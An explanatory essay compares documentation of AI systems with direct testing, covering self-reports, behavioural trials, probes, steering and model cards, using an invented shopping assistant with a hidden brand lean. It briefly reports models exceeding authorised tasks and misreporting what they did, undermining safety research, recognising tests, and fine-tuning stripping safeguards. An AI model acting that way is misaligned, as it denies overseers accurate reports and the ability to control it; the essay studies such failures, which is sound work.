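# Can an AI system account for itself when tested directly, and why documentation is no substitute

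## What would it mean for an AI system to account for itself?

An AI system accounts for itself when people learn what it does, and why, from the system rather than from its makers. The more usual source is documentation, which people write about the system, such as the model card a developer publishes alongside a model or the technical file a regulator requires. Direct testing means examining the system itself, by questioning it, observing its behaviour over many trials, or measuring the numbers it computes internally. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn from huge quantities of text and generate replies a fragment at a time. They are unusual to test because a tester can ask one about itself in plain English and get a fluent reply. Researchers call such a reply a self-report, and it may be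 false even if it reads well.

### A shopping assistant

In this invented example, a kitchenware retailer further trains a general-purpose language model on several thousand sample conversations so that it can act as a shopping assistant on the retailer's website. In those conversations, the assistant nearly always recommends a kettle by Ostrel, a brand on which the retailer earns a higher margin. After this training, the assistant tends to recommend Ostrel to customers.

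A customer who suspects this could start with the model card. The retailer lists the underlying model, the languages it handles, its intended use and some test scores, and mentions further training on customer-service dialogues. All of this is accurate, but the card doesn't mention Ostrel, perhaps because whoever wrote it never counted the brands in the training conversations.

The customer asks the assistant whether it favours any brand. The assistant says it doesn't, and that it compares kettles on price, capacity and reviews. Its training conversations were full of polite sentences like this, so it would probably describe itself this way whether or not the description was true.

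A tester then writes descriptions of two kettles with identical specifications and puts the Ostrel name on one. She asks the assistant for a recommendation 1,000 times, swapping the names halfway through. The assistant picks the Ostrel kettle 710 times. The general-purpose model, before the retailer's training, picks it 490 times. The retailer's training therefore made the assistant favor Ostrel, at least for questions worded this way.

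Meanwhile, an engineer with access to the machine records the numbers inside the assistant as it processes each request. Before the first word of the reply appears, she can predict from these numbers whether the assistant will recommend Ostrel. The system therefore already contains information about the outcome, but she can't yet tell whether the assistant uses that information to choose.

All of this is plausible. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. When participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one. When they used a chat assistant instructed to push those titles, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four of them reported noticing any steering. The researchers biased the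 assistant through written instructions rather than training, but a shopper would see the same behaviour either way.

A model can also acquire a preference that nobody planted. For *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 product categories. The models mostly answered Nike when asked to name a running-shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. Parikh also examined preference optimisation, a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers which of the two is better. In three openly published training pipelines, the models' choices from a short list moved towards the commonly recommended brands by 11 to 24 percentage points during this stage. Parikh searched 260,000 of these pairs from one pipeline for requests for shopping advice in the relevant categories, and found the favoured brand in the better-rated answer only three times. There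 may be indirect associations elsewhere in the data, but a developer who summarised the data honestly would have had no brand preference to mention.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A tester examines the system's condition, meaning its weights, behavioural tendencies and internal states at the time of the test.

A language model is a very long calculation. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and mixes them to produce new lists. After the last layer, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

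The weights are the fixed numbers in this calculation. Training sets them through many small adjustments that improve the model's predictions. They don't change afterwards, so the model uses the same weights for a question about kettles as for one about tax law. The activations are the numbers that the calculation produces along the way, and they differ with every input. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) studies OLMo 3 32B, an openly published model with roughly 32 billion weights. Each of the model's 64 layers passes on 5,120 activations for every token.

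Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further after its main training, usually on a much smaller set of examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) distinguishes it from prompt engineering, which changes only the input, and from methods that intervene while the model is generating text. The retailer could have produced much the same lean without changing the weights, by placing a hidden instruction before every conversation. A tester who had a copy of the weights but not the instruction would then correctly find no lean in the weights, but the assistant that customers use would still have one.

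### Three things to ask for

Suppose a customer asks the assistant why it just recommended the Ostrel kettle. A true answer identifies what made the difference in that one calculation, and a tester can check it by changing the supposed reason. If the assistant cites the low price, the tester can raise the price and see whether the recommendation changes.

A general preference for Ostrel would be a tendency of the assistant that exists only across many conversations. Checking for it means counting cases, as the tester did to get 710 in 1,000.

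One can also ask what is happening inside the assistant while it processes the request, such as whether it has in some sense settled on a brand before it lists any pros and cons. To check the answer, a tester has to measure the model's activations, or change them in a known way and see whether the report changes to match. Each question needs its own ground truth, meaning an answer known independently of what the model says, and the ground truth for one question can't be used to check the answer to another. An assistant might correctly report its lean towards Ostrel and still give a false reason for Tuesday's recommendation, as people often do.

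### Answering to a forum

Most writers on AI borrow their definition of accountability from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum may question the actor and then reach a verdict, which can have consequences for the actor. Bovens closely links accountability to answerability because the forum can question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Publishing information is not enough under this definition, because publication does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it.

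Questioning transfers rather well to machines, and parts of it get easier. A tester can ask a language model the same question 1,000 times and clear its memory after each answer, which no parliament can do with a minister. She can also change one word of the question, ask a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, or record the model's activations while it generates the reply.

Obligation and consequences are hard to apply to an AI system. A language model has no office, salary or reputation to lose. The retailer can retrain or withdraw the assistant, which changes what customers get in future, but the retailer bears the cost. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) begins from the complaint that people can't question or sanction today's AI. Yet in the mechanism it proposes, the forum questions "a responsible party" about the AI, and the sanctions may then lead to updates to the AI.

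Philosophers distinguish being answerable, which means that others can intelligibly ask for one's reasons, from being blameworthy, which means being a fitting target of resentment or indignation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies this distinction to the human principal behind an AI agent. The model itself can be answerable in a thin sense without being to blame, since it produces reasons on request. But on this definition, answering means giving one's own reasons for acting as one did, and it is disputed whether the reasons in a model's reply played any part in producing its behaviour.

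In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise. They treat the AI system as a "proxy actor", which means that auditors collect its stated reasons as evidence but nobody ascribes legal personhood or moral guilt to it. When they fine-tuned three models of 9 to 12 billion weights on examples of norm-breaking, the models' stated reasons for their choices shifted from compliance with safety rules towards self-interest. Changing the instructions placed before the conversation could override this shift. The researchers grant that a model may produce its reasons after the fact, but reply that a human forum also judges the explanation it is given, not the hidden process behind it.

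The reply is partly right. Stated reasons do seem to carry traces of the training data, which is what these researchers want them for, but they are much weaker evidence of why one particular kettle came up. A human forum also doesn't have to rely on the explanation alone, because it can cross-examine a witness who remembers the event and risks punishment for lying.

Responsibility therefore stays with people, in the example with the retailer and, behind it, the developer of the general-purpose model. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that answerability is a formality if the public can demand an answer from the official who uses a piece of software but not from the firm that built it, and the software serves the firm's own goals. A help desk that knows nothing about the Ostrel conversations would be in the official's position.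 The assistant's self-report can't replace an answer from the missing party, though it may give a customer something to raise with the retailer.

### How a system was made and how it works

People tend to use the word "transparency" for two kinds of question about AI systems, which Mittelstadt separates in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He uses "transparency" for the people and processes involved in designing, testing and governing a system, and "interpretability" for the system's internal calculations and outward behaviour. He rightly warns that the field has no agreed definitions. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), for example, count information about a system's decision-making under transparency in *Can AI be Auditable?*. They also use a third term, "auditability", for a system's capacity to undergo independent evaluation, whether or not it is transparent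 or explainable.

As Mittelstadt uses the term, a retailer that published every training conversation and its contract with Ostrel would be highly transparent. A careful reader might well guess at a lean, but nobody would know how large it was, or whether the training had worked at all, until someone tested the assistant. The tester with her 710 recommendations has measured the lean but may have no idea how it came about.

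A self-report has the form of documentation because it is a statement about the system. But it is also part of the system's behaviour, shaped by the same training that shaped the recommendations.

### Claims and measurements

Even a fluent self-report needs to be checked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with models similar to the shopping assistant. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 5,000 choices by 100 made-up characters. One character, Macbeth, chose between condos; another, Thor, chose between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers randomly set how much weight each character gave each attribute, from −100 to +100. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights.

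The researchers then used 5,000 new choices to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute. In separate conversations, so that the model couldn't look back at its choices, they asked it how heavily it was weighing each one. For GPT-4o, the stated and measured weights correlated at 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense about what buyers like can't explain the result. The self-reports were much better than guessing but far from reliable, since they account for less than a third of the variation in the measured weights.

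Sometimes a system's account of itself can't be checked. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, an audit of shopping advice, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) needed to know which model was answering ChatGPT users who hadn't logged in. The interface didn't show it. The chatbot named a model when they asked, but they did not rely on the answer because they had no way to verify it.

A measured response is stronger because it is evidence and not merely a claim, but someone still has to argue what it is evidence of. The wording of the question alone can change the result. When Parikh asked models to name a brand, a model gave its own most common answer 89% of the time. When he asked for recommendations and then for a single pick, that same brand made up only 31% of the picks. Neither wording is neutral. How a tester reaches the model also matters. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent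 identical questions, a fraction of a second apart, to ChatGPT's public website and to the API, OpenAI's channel for software developers. On average, only 12% of the websites that either version displayed as sources appeared in both. The tester's 710 in 1,000 is a reliable count, but treating it as a measure of how the assistant treats actual customers requires an argument.

### Reading and changing activations

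Measurements of a model's internals face the same difficulty, and two tools account for much of the work. The simpler is the probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations. It computes a score:

s = w·h + b

h is the list of activations at one chosen layer and token, and w is a list of coefficients, one for each activation. These coefficients belong to the probe and are not the model's weights. w·h is the sum of the activations after each is multiplied by its coefficient, and adding the constant b gives the score s. If h had only three activations, (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, the score would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where e is about 2.718, converts this score to a probability of 0.69.

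To build the probe, a researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels, and tests the probe on new examples. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a probe of this form on the activations at a sentence's last token, with a penalty on large coefficients. For the shop, the label would be whether the assistant went on to recommend Ostrel.

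Steering changes the activations instead of reading them:

h′ = h + αv

The list h is again the original activations. The vector v is a list of the same length that represents a direction, such as "towards Ostrel", and the number α sets how far to push the activations in that direction, with a negative value pushing them the other way. The later layers then work from h′ instead of h. A common way to find v is to record activations on examples with and without the behaviour and subtract one average from the other. If the engineer pushes against the Ostrel direction and the recommendations fall from 710 to about 500, she has evidence that this direction influences the choice, which the probe alone could not give her.

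A failed attempt at steering would not be conclusive, because it might mean that the signal plays no role or only that a single straight line describes it poorly. Braun reports that steering often works on average but has no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on particular inputs, and that strong steering can degrade the text. Steering worked better where examples with and without the behaviour separated cleanly along the chosen direction.

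Probes have a different weakness. They can easily read something from a model's activations even when the model's own report of it is no better than guessing. Rubin and colleagues showed this with an experiment that combined both tools. They gave OLMo nine short numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one sentence, and asked the model which sentence had changed. The vector was four times as long as a typical list of activations at that layer. Early in training, after the model had processed 8.4 billion tokens, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, the rate for guessing among nine. In the released version, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

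They also tried the probe on the network before training, when its weights were still random. It got 37.2% right, against 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels. The network had learned nothing at that point, and a trace of the disturbance had carried through the arithmetic. The shop's engineer has to consider the same possibility, because the customer's request contains both brand names, and some trace of them would probably reach the later layers whether or not the assistant used it.

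## What does documentation tell us about a model, and what can it not tell us?

The retailer's model card follows a format that *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed. Its standard headings include intended use, the factors that affect accuracy, and ethical considerations. The format spread after Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted it. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten published cards with 26 sets of ethical guidelines. All ten had information about data, training and test results, but they covered fairness, explainability and user autonomy much less thoroughly. The researchers suspect that the 2019 template is part of the reason, because it put ethics at the end and left the idea vague.

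### System cards and technical files

A system card covers the whole product, including the model and the filters and other software around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual contents into intended use, details of the model and its data, test results, and known limitations. In the cards from the largest AI companies, test results take up most of the space.

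Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is typical. Anthropic judges that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not invent new ones. In tests of more ordinary misuse, Opus 5.5 gave slightly more harmful replies than its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly to requests about illegal substances. It also did worse in long conversations about tracking and surveillance. When tested as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer by itself, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared.

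So developers do publish unflattering results. But Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, and for one of them, on covert influence campaigns, it used a variant with reduced safety training. Readers can therefore learn a good deal about the model from these tests, but less about the product.

A card like this is largely a record of direct tests, and the tester's 710 kettle recommendations would become documentation too once she wrote them up. So the dispute is about whether reading someone else's tests can replace running your own.

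Technical files serve regulators in a similar way. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists what such a file must contain. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a dataset for measuring how well language models judge legal compliance, contains 120 excerpts from technical documentation describing how developers built and tested each system. All of the systems are fictional, but the excerpts are meant to be plausible, so a well-written file proves little until someone connects it to a real system.

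### The date on the card

Documentation can't replace testing, in part because a document describes a system as it was when somebody last examined it. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model so that it would respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, the update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80%. For the 24 days in between, anyone who used the original card to find out how ChatGPT treats a distressed user was reading about a model that was no longer the default. The card made the product look worse than it was, but an outdated card could just as easily make a product look better than it is.

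Developers can update their documents more often, and some do. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, lists revisions on three dates in February 2026, including a benchmark score corrected from 70.7% to 70.6%. These corrections are careful, but they don't re-test a model that has since changed. None of the ten cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues examined explained how the developer would keep checking accuracy after release.

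In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan, of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, suggests that developers publish fresh results at regular intervals after release, perhaps on a live dashboard. A good dashboard would answer most of the objection that documentation goes out of date, but only if someone kept testing the model.

The objection is also weak for an open model that nobody has altered, because the weights don't change after they are downloaded and the card stays as accurate as it was. The objection is much stronger for an online service, where the company can change the model overnight or serve a different one from the one it tested. It also applies to the shopping assistant, because the original developer wrote its card before the retailer trained the model on the Ostrel conversations.

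### What the author leaves out

Developers also choose what to include in a document, and they tend to make similar choices. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and the documents for five leading models. It counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, so finding the same fact in two cards can take some work. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, the metrics used to test it and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability.

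The researchers then scored the documentation of 50 models. For each topic on a checklist, a program searched the web for public documents, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. Deception was worth 4 points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 possible points. They lost 124 of 200 for hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 of 200 for child safety. Leading companies such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80% overall. The figures for smaller companies are less certain, because the paper gives a range of 40 to 65% in one place and puts many of them below 50% in another.

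These scores measure completeness, not truth. A developer who described a deception test at length and got the result wrong would receive full marks.

Popular models are better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, of which 498 had some form of model card and 376 had fields specifically about safety. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models on the same site, of which only 9.8% had an entry for safety risks. Differences in method probably explain some of this gap. The larger study found no entry for intended use on any model, which more likely reflects how its software reads cards than what developers write.

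A developer can also cover a subject but leave out important details. *EvalCards* (2025) describes an attempt to summarise the published tests of OLMo 2, an open model. The safety result was a single average over six sets of test questions. An average of 80% could mean 80% on every set, or 96% on five sets and zero on the sixth. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports also omit the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

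Documentation sometimes omits safeguards against a failure that has already happened. According to Chan, xAI's chatbot, Grok, made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 because of an unauthorised change to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The version of xAI's risk management framework dated 20 August contains no measures to prevent such changes. Chan adds that frameworks of this kind tend to concentrate on catastrophic risks. That may explain the omission, but readers still can't learn from the framework whether the same thing could happen again.

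The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that American anti-fraud and consumer-protection law already punishes false or misleading statements about AI, and that new disclosure laws are producing many more specific statements for others to compare. This should discourage lying in documentation, but it does less to prevent omissions like those in the retailer's card, where every sentence is accurate.

A better safeguard is to let outsiders do some of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Cards do sometimes include unfavourable findings from outside testers. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises one case, in which the UK institute found Claude Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than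 older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test its own behaviour. Anthropic published the result, though the reviewers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, complain that it did so quietly beneath a reassuring headline. A careful reader could at least find it, unlike the Ostrel lean.

Outsiders have a harder time checking a developer's conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi disputes Anthropic's conclusion that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. He cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, so it doesn't prove Anthropic wrong. But someone who read only the card would have had no competing estimate to consider.

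### Claims that readers can't check

Readers often can't check the claims that documentation does include. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, 2026) graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. The study used a three-point scale aligned with the principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body. It rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the remaining 41.8% in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

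These grades measure how well a document supports its claims, so an unsubstantiated claim may still be true and a well-supported one may be out of date. Mahule's interval of 33.5% to 42.8% around the overall figure accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for a grader who was too strict or too lenient. The sample mixes developers' cards with benchmark reports, and the result may not apply to the much longer system cards of the largest companies.

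In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury asked the stricter question of whether an outsider could confirm a claim using only the information released with it. Of 61 claims by 12 developers, just 21% could be confirmed this way. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and missing access to the context in which the developer ran the test.

Publishing raw results would fix much of this. If a developer released every test question, reply and grade, readers could break the OLMo 2 safety average into its six parts and look for mistakes in the grading. They still couldn't repeat every test. Simula's reviewers found that several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings the company doesn't offer to the public.

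### What nobody has found out

Third, authors can't document what they don't know, such as the brand preferences that Parikh's models picked up without anyone planting them.

The largest companies have the same problem. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks and, in some tests, didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI was also reviewing what its newer models had done during testing and said it could uncover more incidents. OpenAI couldn't have included those incidents in a system card before it found them.

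More testing doesn't always fill this gap in our knowledge. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers two Anthropic models that expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. This problem affects direct tests as much as the documents that record them, so it isn't a reason to prefer either.

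A defender of documentation could reply that full publication lets readers discover what the author missed. If the retailer published its several thousand training conversations, a customer could count the Ostrel kettles in an afternoon. This is a good reason to publish training data, but her count would describe the data and not the assistant, and with Parikh's data she would have found almost nothing.

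Writing a document can even make it harder to find out whether a system is safe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a file of arguments and evidence meant to show that it was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot pipe. Although the aircraft was available to inspect, the compilers assumed it was safe because it had been in service for more than 30 years, and their work only confirmed what they already believed. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that people would think about what could go wrong. A developer who fills in a safety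 template for a model it already considers safe could easily make the same mistake.

### New questions

Finally, a reader can't put a new question to a document. A customer who wonders about kettle brands will find an answer only if the retailer anticipated the question. Chan gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model. OpenAI intends its models to stay within an agreed scope and to pause for clarification or approval where appropriate. The card covers isolated test environments and the destruction of data, but it contains no clear evaluation of whether the model pauses when it should, so a reader who notices the omission can't learn the answer from the card.

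Some researchers have tried to make documentation interactive, and Puhlfürß and colleagues mention an *Interactive Model Card* by Crisan and colleagues. Readers who can only sort and filter existing results still depend on the tests that someone chose to run. But if they can type in descriptions of two kettles and see which one the model recommends, they are using the card to test the model themselves.

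Raw results can answer some of a reader's questions. With all 1,000 of the tester's conversations, she could find out whether the lean was stronger for expensive kettles, if the tester had varied the prices, but she couldn't find out anything about toasters. She could ask the retailer, as a forum should be able to do under Bovens's definition of accountability, but the retailer would have to test the assistant before it could answer.

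This makes the fourth step the strongest. Better documents can considerably weaken the other three, but a new question about behaviour needs a new test unless someone has already recorded the answer. Readers shouldn't have to run 1,000 trials to make a small decision, and a competent stranger's published test is often better than a bad test of their own.

### What only documentation supplies

Testers also can't learn some things from the system, such as the full contents of its training data. They can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages from its training text, but they can't compile an inventory this way or find out who supplied the text and on what terms. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want developers to record where their data came from and how they cleaned it, with digital signatures that would let an auditor detect tampering.

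Without this information, even test results can be hard to interpret. If the training data included a benchmark's questions and answers, which developers call contamination, a high score might mean only that the model had memorised them. Simula's reviewers found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did, but criticised the company for no longer disclosing certain details.

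Rules that require developers to disclose data don't always achieve much. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) attributes this to requirements that don't match the rules' goals, weak enforcement, and disclosures that don't change what developers do or what the public understands. The retailer might satisfy such a rule by reporting how many training conversations it used and in which languages, but customers would understand Ostrel no better.

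People also have to write down a model's intended use. The same model might run a shop's help desk or answer patients' questions at a clinic, where poor medical advice matters far more. A tester can't tell from a model's behaviour alone whether the developer intended that behaviour. The retailer might have chosen the Ostrel conversations for the higher margin, or used whatever conversations it had. The assistant would recommend the same kettles in both cases, but the retailer would have to explain a different decision in each.

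In the documents for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Simula's reviewers found a background security measure that reduces performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. A tester who didn't know about this design decision might mistake the weak answers for a limit of the model's ability.

Finally, a tester needs a standard, and some developers publish one in a model spec, a document that sets out how they intend a model to behave. According to Chan, only OpenAI and Anthropic had done so when he wrote. OpenAI's spec, for example, prohibits sexual content involving minors in all circumstances, so a tester who gets such content from a model has found a clear violation. Other standards are harder to apply, and Chan doubts that the difference between 95% and 98% adherence would always mean much.

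A spec is no evidence of how a model behaves. Chan points out that a developer could respond to public criticism by rewriting the spec without changing the model, and that pressure to prove a model follows its spec might lead developers to make vaguer promises. Developers are also unlikely to publish aims that people would object to, so a secret instruction to favour Ostrel wouldn't appear in any spec.

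Chan suggests that companies that adapt someone else's model might write their own specs, since they know more about how people will use it. If the retailer had promised in such a spec to treat all brands equally, the tester's 710 recommendations would be evidence that it had broken that promise. Without a spec, the retailer could defend them as good salesmanship.

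## What does testing a model directly involve, and what can the tests prove?

How much a tester can learn depends on how much access the developer gives her. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels. Black-box access means sending the system inputs and reading its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or next-token probabilities. White-box access covers everything inside the system, including the weights, and lets the tester fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access means information about the system's development and use, such as training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

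### What each level allows

The kettle trial needed only black-box access. The tester ran it on the general-purpose model too, so testers can compare a model before and after training from outside if both versions are available. Black-box access is also enough for attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. A tester can write these by hand, have a program try thousands of variations, or develop them on another model and see whether they work on the one being tested.

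If she had access to token probabilities, she could tell the assistant to reply with a brand name only and get the probability of "Ostrel" from a single query, where she would otherwise need hundreds of repetitions to estimate it. She could then use her 1,000 queries to test 1,000 different wordings.

An auditor who receives a model's activations can build a probe without any further access to the model. Casper and colleagues' definition of grey-box access includes this auditor. They nevertheless list studying a model's internals as impossible with grey-box access, because the typical grey-box auditor in their summary sees only probabilities.

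Changing activations requires control over the model while it runs. Besides steering, the tester can use activation patching, which replaces some of the model's activations on one request with those recorded on another. She might record the activations at one layer when both kettles carry unfamiliar brand names, insert them at the same layer in a run that mentions Ostrel, and see whether the preference disappears. If it does, the recommendation probably depends on something the assistant computes at or before that layer.

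White-box access also gives her gradients, which are numbers showing how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. She can use them to calculate how to alter a prompt to produce bad behaviour, whereas a black-box tester has to guess.

She can also fine-tune a copy of the model to find out what it can do. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock may still be able to, and a little training may be enough to make it answer. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. If anyone can download a model's weights, a high refusal rate therefore describes only the released copy, and users can change their own copies in an afternoon.

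If the tester has the weights from before and after the retailer's training, she can also compare the internals of the two versions. If her probe predicts Ostrel recommendations equally well from the activations of both, it may be detecting little more than the brand names in the request. A signal that appears only in the retrained assistant is better evidence that the retailer's training produced it.

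A developer who worries about theft can let auditors run any computation on a model without letting them copy its weights. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access and say it permits all the same tests as full access.

Outside-the-box access mostly helps an auditor choose tests. An auditor who has read the retailer's training conversations will start by testing the model on kettles instead of possibly spending a week on toasters.

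Casper and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on queries alone. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They also can't tell from outside whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. And a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the fault. After such training, the assistant might treat identical kettles equally but still steer a customer towards Ostrel when she describes her kitchen.

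### Three thousand clean trials

Even a large and careful set of trials can miss rare failures. Suppose the tester runs 3,000 independent trials to find out whether the assistant ever tells customers that they can safely switch on an empty kettle, and it never does.

Let p be the true failure rate. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all 3,000 go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. She now looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

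(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 0.000998, or about 0.1%. If the failure rate were any higher, she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures, which is what "below 0.1% with 95% confidence" means. When the number of trials is large, dividing 3 by that number gives a close approximation of the upper limit.

A rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. The real number could be zero, but her trials can't prove it. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, she would need about three million clean trials, and a person or an automated system would have to read every reply.

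The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If she wrote 30 questions and asked each one 100 times, and the assistant's failures depended entirely on the question, she would in effect have run only 30 trials. The same formula then gives a limit of about 9.5%.

Her trials must also resemble real use. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results mean much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said in the same report that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a single model to a whole system, and then to several systems working together. The retailer's assistant is a fairly easy case because customers mostly ask it about kitchenware.

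### Counting the right thing

A limit on the failure rate applies only to what the tester counted as a failure. Batalis, who works with the technology and security research centre CSET, recommends reading a safety evaluation like any other scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that measurement supports (*What Did We Actually Measure?*, 2026).

*Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives recommendations on the same problem from Anthropic's engineering team, based on experience rather than an experiment. Anthropic uses "safety evaluation" to mean a measurement of how readily a model causes or contributes to harm, not of what it is capable of doing.

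Developers often measure this by counting refusals, which can mislead. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on such a test, yet it would turn away people who needed help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. Anthropic also warns, according to Ryan, that small decisions about format, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, can change the results. Such effects can be large. In Parikh's brand experiments, asking for a name and asking for a recommendation produced different favourites.

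Testing one message at a time can also miss problems that emerge over a conversation. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes Anthropic's example of a user who is planning a romance scam. The user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and each question looks innocent by itself. To test for this, Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and adapt to the replies. The tested model fails if any of its replies in the conversation is inappropriate. Even 3,000 acceptable first replies would put no upper limit on how often the model goes wrong by the fifth reply.

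Developers increasingly use AI models to grade the replies too. According to Kumari, Anthropic says these graders may overlook harmful information or give higher grades to longer answers and to models from their own developer, among other weaknesses. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the tester's limit on the failure rate after 3,000 trials without a recorded failure is about 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Because of these weaknesses, Anthropic wants developers to check the graders against human experts, which would also give them an estimate of how many failures the graders miss.

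### When a product recognises the test

Better questions and better graders don't help if a product behaves well only while someone is testing it. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test, in which a car follows a set driving pattern on rollers in a laboratory. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect the test, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They would have kept passing the laboratory test however many times an inspector repeated it. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

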